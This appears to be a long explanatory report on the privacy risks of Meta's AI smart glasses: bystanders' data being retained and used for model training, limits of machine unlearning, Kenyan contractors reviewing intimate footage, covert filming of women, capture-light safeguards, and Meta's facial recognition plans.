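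The picture of the cake has gone to Meta, and the woman probably saw no light when the wearer asked about it. He won't find the picture in his gallery. If the setting Komando describes works as its name suggests, he could have switched it off beforehand to stop Meta from storing the picture. Deleting it afterwards is less straightforward, because Meta's advice to shop staff on deleting history covers live sessions but doesn't mention single questions. The woman could ask him to look for the picture in the app, but she would have to know it existed.

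Meta may keep the recording of his question, which includes her voice, for a year. He can find, play and delete it in his voice activity log, but she cannot because the log belongs to his account. If she mentioned a hospital appointment during the call, a reviewer might hear her say so in an altered voice.

She depends on the man's goodwill for all three copies, and if she learns of them after he has left, she also has to find him again. She could write to Meta instead, but the company would have as much trouble finding her in its files as finding the waiter. The law where she lives largely determines whether Meta would have to try.

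### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

Even if a wearer agrees to delete a recording, Meta may already have trained a model on it. Meta promises to stop using a voice recording to improve its products once someone deletes it. This promise covers future training, but not models Meta has already trained on the recording. The same problem arises with the picture of the cake.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, software gives the model an example, compares its answer with the right one and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next example. The cake picture slightly changes a great many numbers, but the finished model does not contain it as a file that someone could find and erase. Each later adjustment starts from the numbers the earlier ones produced, so nobody can simply subtract the picture's effect from the model.

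The dependable way to remove a picture's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model from the beginning without it. For a large model this can cost millions of dollars, so a company is unlikely to do it for one bystander. Researchers in machine unlearning are looking for cheaper methods. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove a picture, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. But the developer has to plan for this before training starts, and the combined system can be less accurate on harder tasks because each model has seen only part of the data.

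Other methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested several of these on language models. With methods that also tried to keep the model useful, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After the researchers rounded the models' numbers to save memory, a common step before putting a model to use, the figure rose to 83%, which showed that the methods had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it. The tests used text, so the percentages may not carry over to a model trained on pictures.

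Deleting a picture therefore helps most before Meta trains on it. A bystander who does not know about the picture has little chance of acting in time, so the default settings matter more than the delete button.

A trained model is still unlikely to reproduce the woman's face. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tried to make the image generator Stable Diffusion reproduce pictures from its training data. They focused on the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, which a model is most likely to memorise, and recovered about a hundred. A model is much less likely to memorise a stranger in the background of one picture of a cake. Deleting the stored file would therefore remove most of the risk of a leak, even if the model had already learned from the picture without her consent.

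## Who has looked at the footage?

Contract workers in Nairobi have looked at some of the footage, including clips of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten revealed this in a joint investigation on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*. The workers were employed by Sama, an outsourcing company that labels data for AI developers and had a contract with Meta.

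### What the workers told the reporters

The two newspapers worked with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya, and interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels. Several had labelled images, video or speech for Meta, but others had worked on unrelated projects, so fewer than 30 could describe the footage first-hand. The reporters also spoke to former Meta employees in the United States.

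Fortune (2026) and many other outlets quoted one worker as saying, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies". Workers also described seeing bank cards and people watching pornography. Newswav quotes one who had seen sex scenes in which a participant was wearing the glasses. In another clip, a man put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room, and his wife then came in and changed her clothes. DIGIT reports that several labellers thought the wearers clearly did not realise they were sharing such things.

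The reporters did not see the footage or enter the rooms where people label it. Sama bars staff from bringing recording devices to work, according to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*. The rule protects the people in the clips, but it also means the public evidence of what the clips show is almost entirely testimony. The reporters tried a pair of the glasses and found that the assistant would not work without sending data to Meta. Their test confirmed that data leaves the phone, but it could not show which data reached Nairobi.

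The main claim is still well supported. Several workers gave similar accounts, and Meta confirmed that contractors review some of what people share with its assistant. The accounts don't establish how common intimate footage was, since a labeller might say they "see everything" whether they saw one such clip a month or ten a day.

### What a labeller does

Meta sends a portion of the assistant's answers to contractors, who rate them for accuracy and usefulness, as UploadVR explains. It does this because the model has no correct answers to check its own against, and wearers may not report its mistakes. If the assistant misread the date on a milk carton, for example, most people would just throw out the milk or drink it rather than report the mistake.

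In such a task, the labeller sees the picture with the question and the answer, reads the carton, and marks the answer as wrong. The labeller may also type in the right date. Developers collect many such judgements and train the model to give more answers like those people rated highly. They can also use the ratings to find what the model is bad at reading, such as faint print or dates in an unfamiliar format.

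When labellers have to outline and name objects, Meta's AI sometimes suggests an outline and the labeller only corrects it, according to The Decoder. This is quicker, but the labeller still has to look at the picture, so someone labelling everything in a bedroom will also see any person in it.

Techweez (2026) reports that Sama's staff also reviewed recorded conversations. Speech labellers typically listen to a recording and correct any words that the software transcribed incorrectly.

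Amazon, Google and Apple have used contractors in similar ways for their own assistants. In 2019 The Guardian reported that contractors were hearing private moments through Apple's Siri, and Apple then made human review opt-in. Google lets Gemini users opt out. UploadVR found no such choice for Meta AI, although the newer setting for storing visual data may since have given some wearers one.

### How blurring works, and how it fails

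Meta's filter is meant to blur faces and licence plates before contractors see a picture. Software of this kind searches the image for patterns that resemble a face, draws a box around each match, and blurs the pixels inside the box until the features are unrecognisable. It leaves any face it fails to detect unblurred.

Software has more trouble finding faces that are poorly lit, turned away, half hidden or reflected in a mirror, which are all common in a bedroom or bathroom. Video is harder than photos because the software must find the face in every frame. A minute of video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. If a face is in view throughout and the software finds it in 99% of them, the other 18 still show the face, and a labeller can pause on any of them.

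Workers told the Swedish newspapers that the blurring sometimes failed, and a former Meta employee said it was less reliable in poor light. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* states that the footage was not anonymised, but the workers' accounts support only the weaker claim that Meta's filter was unreliable.

Perfect blurring would have hidden the identity of the woman in the bedroom, but a stranger would still have watched her undress, which is what the senators object to. To prevent that, Meta would have to detect nudity and withhold the whole clip. Its public statements about filtering do not make clear whether it tried. If it did, the workers' accounts suggest that they still saw a good deal of nudity.

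### How did the pictures reach Nairobi?

Much of the coverage does not distinguish between pictures that wearers sent to the assistant on purpose, pictures they sent by accident, and pictures they never sent. The difference matters because a clearer notice might help with pictures sent on purpose but would do nothing about those never sent.

Meta says that contractors review only what users choose to share, according to Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) in *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*. This must be true of many pictures. It could also explain some of the bank cards if wearers wanted help reading them, though those wearers may have expected only a machine to look.

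Fortune wrote in March that the footage came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. That is hard to reconcile with UploadVR's account, or with the Swedish newspapers' finding that users could not turn the processing off. The confusion may come from the app's separate setup question about "Additional Data".

Accidents are a better explanation for the most intimate clips. When Meta introduced visual questions in early 2024, the wearer had to say "Hey Meta, look and" before asking. Later that year, Meta changed the assistant to detect whether a request needed a picture. UploadVR points out that this made accidental pictures far more likely, because the glasses can mistake ordinary talk for "Hey Meta" and then treat what follows as a request that needs a picture.

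A misheard phrase would normally produce a single still picture, though, and the workers described video. A live AI session fits that better, and Jacobs attributes the footage to this feature in *Meta's smart glasses raise privacy alarms as data labelers review intimate recordings*. A wearer could easily start a session, forget about it and put the glasses down beside the bed. The link to live AI is an inference, because the labellers saw the clips but not what had started them. Some wearers may have known that the session was running but not imagined that a person would watch it.

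There is little evidence that Meta took material that wearers never sent. UploadVR writes that neither Meta nor its contractors view ordinary photos and videos, and no public document contradicts this. The recording fault of October 2026 is weak evidence that Meta took unsent material, because the complaints were about sound and came eight months after the Swedish investigation. The workers' testimony can't rule it out, because an ordinary video of a couple having sex would look the same on a labeller's screen as one from a live session.

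Meta could probably settle the matter from its own records. It would need to say how many of the clips it sent to Sama began with a live session, how many began with a spoken question, and how many of those questions its systems later marked as false wakes.

In its reply to the investigation, Meta also said the capture light always comes on when the glasses take pictures. UploadVR accepts this, but the claim conflicts with Meta's own guidance for bystanders, at least for single questions on newer models. If the bedroom clip came from a live session, the light would have been on, and the woman either missed it or did not know what it meant.

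### The end of Sama's contract

Meta paused its work with Sama while it looked into the workers' claims, and later ended the contract. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. Sama disputed this. A Kenyan workers' organisation said Meta ended the contract because staff had spoken to the press, as Digital Trends' *Meta’s creepiest lawsuit in recent years* reports.

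Sama announced the loss of the contract less than seven weeks after the newspapers published their investigation, so the investigation probably influenced the decision. The timing doesn't show that Meta meant to punish the workers. Meta may have concluded that Sama handled sensitive footage badly, or it may have objected to Sama's staff discussing confidential work. It could describe either as a failure to meet its standards, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which standards Meta had in mind.

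On 16 April, Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. Most worked on the Meta contract, though it is unclear how many had handled footage from the glasses. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to change course to save the jobs, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. It offered the workers counselling and help with the transition.

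The Oversight Lab, a digital rights group in Nairobi, said that the workers had to leave by 22 April and that such short notice was illegal. Sama said it was following section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which covers redundancies. That section allows an employer to pay a month's wages in place of a month's notice, so six days' notice is not necessarily illegal. HapaKenya (2026) reports that The Oversight Lab was advising the workers on their legal options.

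Something similar had happened to Sama's workers in 2023, when more than 250 people who moderated Facebook posts lost their jobs as that work ended. A group of 187 former moderators is seeking $1.6 billion in compensation over their dismissal, working conditions and lack of mental health support, according to *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Over Privacy* (Ngugi, 2026). Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear claims against it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled against the company in September 2024.

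Within two months of describing what they were told to watch, the labellers who had objected to the footage were out of work. So were hundreds of their colleagues, many of whom had presumably said nothing to anyone. Workers at Meta's other contractors have probably noticed, and whatever Meta's reasons were, this could make similar accounts harder to get.

### Does the review continue elsewhere?

Contractors probably still review wearers' pictures despite the end of one contract, though nobody outside Meta seems to know where. In July 2026, three months after the redundancies, Fortune (2026) still described the review in the present tense, writing that contractors "may sometimes review" media that people share with Meta AI. Meta's terms also still allow this.

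Meta could send the labelling work to other companies. In 2025 it bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling companies. Scale's subsidiary Remotasks has used Kenyan workers. There is no public evidence that Scale labels footage from the glasses.

The amount of material could also grow. The Financial Times reported in July that Meta was testing prototype glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. If Meta sold such glasses and reviewed even a small fraction of what they captured, its contractors would see many more moments that wearers had not chosen to share.

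### What the regulators did

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, called the claims "concerning" in early March and wrote to Meta to ask how it was meeting its legal obligations. Meta also received a letter from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the European Union because its European headquarters is in Dublin. Both regulators requested information, which is a step short of a formal investigation.

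On 4 March, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission what it would do to make Meta comply with EU privacy law. In their question, *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta’s smart glasses* (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026), they raised the issues of consent and the transfer of personal data to Kenya, and noted that sources doubted whether Meta could guarantee anonymity in practice.

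It is uncertain how much of the Nairobi footage came from Europe. UploadVR describes live AI as available in the United States and Canada. If the intimate videos came from live sessions, most of the people in them were probably in North America, where European regulators have little authority. European wearers could still ask the assistant single questions, and contractors may have reviewed the accompanying pictures.

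Kenya's regulator has a different claim to the case, because the labelling took place in Kenya. On 6 March the Oversight Lab petitioned the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, asking whether the people in the recordings had agreed to let Meta train AI on their images, voices and conversations. More than 150 organisations and individuals backed the petition. On 31 March the office confirmed that it had already begun investigating and promised to publish its findings, according to The Standard's *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses*. It does not appear to have published them by early December. Even if the office finds that people had not agreed, it can fine a company at most five million shillings, or less than $40,000. Its findings could matter more than the fine, because it can demand records from Sama that journalists could not get.

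In October the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a statement on smart glasses in general. The board said that neither the maker of the glasses nor the provider of a linked service can pass its legal duties on to the wearer. This weakens any defence based only on the wearer's choice to share a picture, though the statement is not binding and contains no finding about Sama.

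Ireland's Data Protection Commission addressed AI training again on 4 December. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) reports that several technology companies have dropped plans to train AI on people's private messages. It also warns that companies may not train on "special category data" unless they fully comply with EU law. This category includes information about a person's health or sex life, so it could cover some of what the workers in Nairobi described. The statement does not mention glasses or name any of the companies.

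## How have wearers filmed people covertly, and do Meta's safeguards stop it?

Men wearing Meta's glasses have secretly filmed women at work, at the gym and on the beach, then posted the videos for large audiences. Meta has made it harder to record with the capture light blocked. Its safeguards do much less to stop a man from filming a stranger with the light visible, and she may never notice it while they talk.

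### The massage parlour videos

In October 2025, 404 Media's *Meta's Ray-Ban Glasses Users Film and Harass Massage Parlor Workers* described Instagram videos in which men walked into massage parlours across the United States and asked the women working there for sex. The accounts that posted the videos had hundreds of thousands of followers and millions of views. Some of the women laughed or dismissed the men, and others did not understand the request. A few discussed specific sex acts and their prices.

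The women did not appear to know the men were filming. Some videos showed the parlour's sign as the man went in, so viewers could find the address. 404 Media warned that this put the workers at risk from the police and violent extremists, citing a man who shot and killed eight people at massage parlours in 2021.

The videos are strong evidence that the practice exists, since the men published them. The claim that the women were unaware is based on how they behaved on screen, though a woman who knew about the camera would be unlikely to quote a price for an illegal service. The investigation doesn't establish how many wearers do this, because it covered accounts that already had large audiences.

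### The Sydney study of pickup artists

Pickup artists are men who approach women they don't know and teach or show off their methods online. Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney collected 350 Instagram videos that pickup artists posted between September 2023 and March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*. They searched for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use, and kept videos of unsolicited approaches to women in public or semi-public places. They released their paper, *Harm Through the '#RizzCam'*, as a preprint in August 2026.

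Researchers classified around 60% of the interactions in a subset of the covert videos as potential harassment, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). Many of the women looked uneasy or tried to get away, and the men often persisted after a refusal. In about 43% of the videos, the women also faced abusive comments online, a few of which revealed personal details. The people who posted the videos had left comments open on 93.3% of them.

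The 60% figure covers only some of the 350 videos. The rate across all of them is probably lower, because the researchers found that more covert filming tended to go with more serious harassment.

The researchers also kept videos that looked staged or scripted, because staging is often hard to detect and a staged video can still make the behaviour seem normal. This makes sense for studying what Instagram's audience sees, but it makes the 60% less reliable as a measure of real victims, since some of the women may have been acting.

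The link between covertness and severity has several possible explanations. Hiding the camera may embolden a man, or a man who plans to behave badly may take more trouble to hide it. Researchers who see a distressed woman may also be more likely to conclude that she didn't know about the camera. They can't distinguish between these explanations using only a collection of finished videos.

### What happened to the women afterwards

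Interviews with the women describe what happened after they were filmed, which the Sydney study could learn little about from videos. In January 2026 the BBC reported on a woman whose phone number appeared with the video a man had made of her. According to 404 Media, strangers phoned her for weeks, and one asked if she knew "how easy that made you look". Men also came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details.

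The BBC also spoke to a woman it called Alice. A man in smart glasses had approached her in a London shopping centre, and she thought they were having a normal conversation. About 40,000 people watched the footage, and she then became a victim of extortion, according to Digital Trends' *The privacy nightmare of smart glasses turns real*.

Toluwa Omitowoju found out she had been covertly filmed when friends, and people she had not spoken to in years, sent her the video. She told CBS News in August 2026 that it had drawn "probably over 200,000 views" across several platforms (*Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*).

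A video becomes more dangerous when viewers can identify the woman in it. Milica Stilinovic, a researcher on the Sydney team, points out that pickup artists like to ask for an Instagram handle because it seems less pushy than asking for a phone number. A woman can block one man's calls, but anyone who sees her handle in a video can use it to look for her name and location. Giving him a false handle may protect her better than any of Meta's safeguards would.

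### How common is it?

Nobody has measured how many wearers film people covertly. The Sydney researchers searched specifically for pickup videos, so their sample cannot show how common covert filming is among wearers. The interviews may make the typical case look worse than it is, because women who suffered badly have more reason to talk to a reporter. Women who never learn about a video don't appear in any count.

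Meta told CNN that "small numbers of users" misuse its products, according to GoTranscript's *Smart Glasses Spark Concern Over Covert Public Filming (Full Transcript)*. Even a small share of users could be a large problem. If one in a thousand of the seven million pairs sold in 2025 were used to film women covertly, 7,000 wearers could each film dozens of women in a month.

Pickup artists aren't the only people who film covertly. *Smart Glasses Being Used By Teen Boys To Harass Girls* (Prada, 2026) reports that students have filmed classmates and school staff with Meta's Ray-Bans. A reporter for the Columbia Journalism Review watched Jonathan Choe, who posts news videos to a large following, switch on his pair in Skid Row, the centre of Los Angeles's homeless population. Choe said the key was to "blend into the woodwork". Journalists have long filmed covertly when they thought the story justified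 it, and Choe wasn't trying to pick anyone up, but the people on the pavement had no more chance to object than the women filmed by pickup artists.

YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) reports that police and prosecutors have opened cases in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States. The outlet is little known and the cases may not lead to convictions, so the report is weak evidence of how common covert filming is. But it suggests that covert filming with the glasses extends well beyond English-speaking influencers.

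### What Meta knew before the 2021 launch

The senators' charge that Meta foresaw these risks is well supported, because Meta published them itself. In its first human rights report, Meta (2022) described an internal analysis it carried out before launching Ray-Ban Stories. The risks it identified included "informed consent from bystanders", the safety of wearers, and harm to vulnerable groups such as women and children, minorities and human rights defenders. Meta also anticipated visual search and cloud data storage, which are close to the senators' current concerns about AI.

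In the same report, Meta distinguishes full human rights impact assessments, which take years on average, from quicker due diligence exercises, which take weeks or months. It says it commissions full assessments for "ground-breaking new products", but Ray-Ban Stories, its first camera glasses, got the quicker kind of review.

By contrast, Meta hired an outside organisation, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights effects of encrypting private messages. The assessment took two years, and Meta published it in full with a response to each recommendation. Meta can truthfully tell the senators that it did human rights due diligence on the glasses, but they asked whether that work was detailed, and it is doubtful that a short internal exercise qualifies.

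Critics in 2022 thought Meta had acknowledged the privacy risks of its smart glasses without offering solutions. PetaPixel's *Meta Admits Smart Glasses Put Privacy at Risk, Offers No Solutions* (2022) makes this criticism in its title. DIYPhotography's *Meta acknowledges Ray-Ban Stories smart glasses privacy issues* interpreted Meta's report as leaving wearers to deal with the problem. SiliconANGLE (2022) was slightly less critical, noting that Meta had worked with outside organisations to reduce the risks.

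Ray-Ban Stories had a capture light from the start, and the wearer had to press a button or speak a command to record, so "no solutions" goes too far. But having to press a button doesn't stop someone who wants to film, and the light only helps bystanders who see it. In September 2021, days after the launch, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said Meta had not shown that it had tested the light thoroughly in the field.

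Meta's later reporting adds little. In its latest human rights report, which covers 2025, the year of the massage parlour videos, Meta (2026) praises the glasses for helping people with disabilities. The report's table on privacy risks describes a secure way of processing WhatsApp messages and a lawsuit over "nudify" apps, but not the glasses. Meta still takes its list of main risks from a company-wide assessment from 2022, before it began selling Ray-Ban Meta.

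### Do bystanders notice the light?

The capture light can work well when the person being filmed is close by and knows what it means. Someone sitting across a café table from the wearer, for example, can tell him to stop when he starts to film. The light may work less well for strangers, who may have a few seconds to notice a small light on the frame while deciding how to respond to the wearer.

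The research on the glasses themselves mostly consists of opinions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, summarises a study in which 15 wearers described filming around other people. The wearers thought glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity could keep others from noticing or understanding the light. They had no obvious reason to criticise their own glasses, but the study recorded what they believed about bystanders and did not measure how many bystanders saw the light.

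In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee, Egelman and colleagues (2015) switched on a laptop's webcam light while people worked, and later checked who had noticed. The light was noticed by 45% of people doing tasks on the computer, but only 5% of those working on paper in front of it. With a new warning that added symbols on the screen, the figures rose to 93% and 59%.

The laptop experiment is a poor guide to how people notice the light on the glasses. That light blinks, and a woman talking to the wearer is looking roughly towards it, so she may be more likely to see it. But the people in the experiment had other advantages, since they were sitting still in good light and nobody was pestering them. The results suggest that noticing depends heavily on what a person is paying attention to, and that a better warning can help a great deal. Meta could run a similar experiment cheaply by having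 wearers talk to volunteers with the light on, then asking the volunteers whether they knew they were being filmed.

Bystanders may also misread the light. Someone who has never heard of the glasses might take it for a reflection or a battery indicator. People who know about the glasses might assume the camera is off whenever the light is, but on newer models the camera works without the light when the wearer asks the assistant a single question about the view.

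One alternative to a light is a shutter sound, which phones sold in Japan and South Korea have made for years to deter secret photography. In July 2026, Meta argued that a sound loud enough for people nearby to hear would not be practical and that a blinking light was an appropriate warning, according to Fortune. A shutter sound would be hard to hear on a busy street or in a bar, but massage rooms and changing rooms are quiet. Sound and light fail in different places, so glasses with both would warn more people than glasses with only one.

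Researchers have also tried having bystanders do the signaling. In BystandARIA, a system that *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* reviews, the bystander signals with a light and software processes the camera's feed. That might suit an office where everyone has agreed to take part, but on the street women would have to carry a device to protect themselves from other people's glasses.

### What do the checks on the light prevent?

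Some people have disabled the light on their glasses, a practice that Cole says has gone on for years. The glasses already blocked recording when something covered the light, and in July 2026 Meta announced that the camera on second-generation models would also shut off if the glasses detected that someone had tampered with or destroyed the light, Fortune reported.

Yildirim instead dates the update to August and describes it as a block on recording when the light is covered. The two accounts may describe separate stages of one change, or Meta may have fixed a weakness in the older check in August. Meta is extending the protection to older models, so it should reach many pairs that people already own.

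Checking for tampering in the camera's software is worthwhile because even an alert bystander has no signal to notice when a wearer records without a light, and a software check is harder to ignore than a rule. Its effectiveness depends on how reliably the glasses recognise tampering, which independent testers would have to establish.

Even a perfect check would only guarantee that the light comes on. It would not have changed the situation of the woman in the shopping centre, because the man's glasses could still have filmed her while working as Meta designed them. It is unclear how many of the known videos were made by wearers who had interfered with the light. If only a small share were, the update would have prevented few of the encounters that gave the glasses their nickname.

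### Has Instagram's ban worked?

The ban denies covert filmers an audience, which may be the more promising approach because a pickup artist who can't post has much less reason to film. Fortune (2026) reported that Instagram announced it in July 2026, after clips of pranks and of men secretly recording women had spread across social media. Instagram's Adam Mosseri said that if people post videos that take advantage of others and harass them, "we're going to take the content down".

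By mid-August, Instagram had disabled several accounts that had gained millions of followers with footage from the glasses, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson said the company removes harassing content "when we find it".

Almost a month after Mosseri's announcement, 404 Media easily found "pages and pages" of short videos of men in smart glasses approaching women who seemed unaware of the camera or repeatedly told the men to stop. Instagram was also recommending videos of people antagonising shop workers. Many such videos were therefore still on Instagram despite the ban, though one reporter's search can't establish what share had been removed by then, and enforcement may have improved since.

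These videos are hard to moderate partly because Instagram mainly looks for obvious violations such as nudity and threats. A pickup video can pass for an ordinary conversation even when the woman is plainly uncomfortable, so it tends to fall into what the University of Sydney calls a "borderline category" that rarely leads to enforcement. A moderator also can't tell from the clip whether the woman gave permission afterwards. Instagram could ask accounts that specialise in such encounters to show that the people filmed agreed, although honest street interviewers would then have to show this too.

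Even with better moderation, the ban would apply only to Instagram. Omitowoju's video spread on several platforms, and Polyester's *How Pick Up Artists Have Evolved Technologically* describes similar videos on TikTok. The ban also takes effect only after a video is posted. If the video includes a phone number, viewers can copy it within seconds and can keep calling even if the post is deleted a day later.

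### Can good manners help?

Meta also publishes advice on wearing the glasses considerately. This can help a well-meaning owner who hasn't thought about it, such as a father who wears his prescription pair to a children's swimming lesson.

Meta's advice is close to useless against someone who films covertly on purpose. A woman can't state a preference about a recording she doesn't know about, and the men in the Sydney videos often carried on after women had made their wishes about the conversation clear. Meta can cite the advice as evidence that it disapproves, but the advice gives nobody a way to enforce it. The audio-only model protects bystanders better because it has no camera, but a pickup artist who wants to film women will not buy it.

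### Is the wearer to blame, or the design?

Meta considers the wearer responsible. When 404 Media asked about the massage parlour videos, a spokesperson replied, "Curious, would this have been a story had they used the new iPhone?" Meta's hardware does have stronger safeguards, since its glasses have a warning light and won't film if somebody covers it, and most phones have neither feature.

Egliston thinks this leaves the burden on the wrong people. He and several colleagues wrote in 2021 that the safeguards were inadequate, and he told 404 Media that Meta had relied on a light and on an expectation that users "would somehow just behave responsibly". A representative of Refuge, a British charity for survivors of domestic abuse, told Polyester that companies keep releasing devices without properly considering how someone might use them to harm women and girls. That criticism doesn't fully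 apply to Meta, which considered such misuse at least briefly and sold the glasses with a light.

The critics' best argument about design comes from the Sydney researchers, who say that filming from the man's eye level puts viewers in his position, which makes the clip both entertaining and instructive to other pickup artists.

Their argument about reach is stronger still. The comparison with a phone leaves out Meta's ownership of the networks where people watch the videos. Apple sells the iPhone but does not run such a network. Meta runs Instagram and Facebook, and its *AI glasses for social media* promotes the glasses as "social-media-ready capture tools" that work with both. Meta therefore gives wearers both a camera and an audience, and can profit from the attention the videos attract.

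None of this proves that the glasses have increased harassment. Pickup artists posted hidden-camera videos long before 2023, and some of the men in the Sydney sample would presumably have found another way to film. The sample begins in September 2023, a month before Ray-Ban Meta went on sale, so it has almost no earlier period for comparison. Better evidence would be a count of such videos from, say, 2019 onwards that separates those filmed with phones from those filmed with glasses.

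Meta could make the videos less rewarding without waiting for that count. It decides which videos Instagram recommends, and it could stop promoting secretly filmed encounters with strangers without first establishing that each one was harassment. The men could still post the videos, but far fewer people would watch them.

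## Will the glasses identify strangers by their faces?

As of early December 2026, the glasses did not identify strangers. Meta had not launched facial recognition on them, although their companion app contained much of the software for it for about five months. If Meta launches it, a man who films a woman in a shopping centre might be able to use the glasses to find her Instagram handle from her face, without asking her. That would depend mostly on whose faces Meta lets the glasses search.

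### From a face to a name

The software first finds a face in the picture. An AI model then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it. Developers train the model so that photos of the same person give more similar lists than photos of different people. The software compares the new template with stored templates and, if one is similar enough, returns the name linked to it.

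The developer decides how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A loose standard produces wrong names, and a strict one misses people the system should recognize. Wrong matches also become more likely as the set of faces grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If the set holds 500 friends, there is about one chance in 2,000 that the glasses mistake a passing stranger for one of them. With a billion accounts in the set, the same software would find about a thousand wrong matches for every stranger, so it would need a much stricter standard.

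The set of faces the glasses search also determines how exposed a bystander is. If it includes only the tourist's contacts, the glasses cannot identify the waiter, but if it includes everyone with a public Instagram account, the tourist might get the waiter's name and photographs. The waiter could prevent this by making the account private, but that would not help if the glasses searched the open web, where a friend or an employer may have posted a picture.

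A determined wearer can already search the web for a stranger's face. In 2024 two Harvard students used Ray-Ban Metas with PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, to identify strangers on the Boston subway. Meta responded that the glasses have a capture light. Few wearers would bother to connect the glasses to another company's service, as the students had to, but a built-in feature would take no technical skill.

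### What Meta has planned

Meta has given up facial recognition once before. Facebook began using it in 2010 to identify people in users' photos and videos, and shut the system down in November 2021. Meta said at the time that facial recognition had helpful uses, but it cited "growing concerns about the use of this technology as a whole" and said it would delete more than a billion face templates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says Meta stopped only after facing legal and financial consequences. Both reasons probably played a part. Meta has paid about $2 billion to settle lawsuits in Illinois and Texas over the system, though Texas did not sue until after the shutdown.

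The New York Times reported on 13 February 2026 that Meta wanted to bring back facial recognition on its glasses. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026) reprints the story, which is based on internal documents and four people involved in the plans. The feature, known internally as Name Tag, would let a wearer identify people and get information about them through the assistant. Zuckerberg wanted it partly to set the glasses apart from competitors' products.

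Meta was still deciding whom the glasses should recognise. One option was people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, and another was strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Two of the paper's sources said the feature would not let wearers look up everyone they met. The second option would still cover the many strangers who have public Instagram accounts, and the first could also include strangers if following someone on Instagram counted as a connection.

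An internal memo from May 2025 acknowledged "safety and privacy risks". It proposed launching the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns". The memo is strong evidence that Meta expected opposition and hoped to avoid some of it by timing the launch. It is weaker evidence of a settled plan, since it also proposed offering the feature first at a conference for blind people, which Meta did not do that year. Meta told the paper it was "still thinking through options".

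Meta has also worked on "super sensing" glasses, which would run their cameras and sensors continuously to keep a record of the wearer's day. UploadVR reported in May 2025 that the plan was for live AI to run for hours, up from about 30 minutes on the glasses available then. Facial recognition would let the glasses remind wearers of a task when they see a colleague. It would also put more bystanders at risk, because glasses that watch for colleagues all day have to check every passing face, rather than only the person a wearer asks about.

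### The code in the app

On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had already put code for the feature in its live companion app. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that the feature did not appear to be switched on, but that Meta had added core components as early as January. Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses* explains that the code could turn faces into biometric signatures (templates) and compare them with a database on the user's device.

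A security researcher who publishes as Buchodi released a separate analysis the same day. Space Daily's *Meta's smart glasses companion app was downloaded more than 50 million times* (2026) reports that Buchodi found three AI models, a biometric database and an alert reading "Person Recognized". EFF then confirmed the findings by static analysis (examining code without running it), so the code's existence is well established. This kind of analysis cannot show whether Meta ever used the code on anyone's face. The 50 million downloads also don't measure how many phones had the code, since some people will have deleted the app or replaced their phones.

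The system also stored unrecognised faces on the phone, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). This could have a harmless purpose, such as letting a wearer add a new colleague's name after they have met a few times. But the phone could also build up a collection of strangers' templates that the wearer could label after learning their names.

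Meta removed nearly all of the code in an update on 5 June, a day after WIRED's report, and denied that the timing was related. The denial is hard to believe, though Meta may have meant that it had already scheduled the removal. Meta would not tell WIRED whether the feature would return or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

Meta told reporters in June that it was still only exploring the technology. The code shows that the work had already gone well beyond thinking through options when Meta described it that way to the Times in February. It does not prove that Meta had decided to launch, because companies often put unfinished features in an app to test them.

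Meta has not dropped the idea since. In July its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was exploring several uses, including one for visually impaired people, according to *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent from August for a system that identifies people by their faces and assembles video clips into a highlight reel of the wearer's evening. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence of a launch. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a guide to the company's September event, lists new glasses but no facial recognition among the main announcements.

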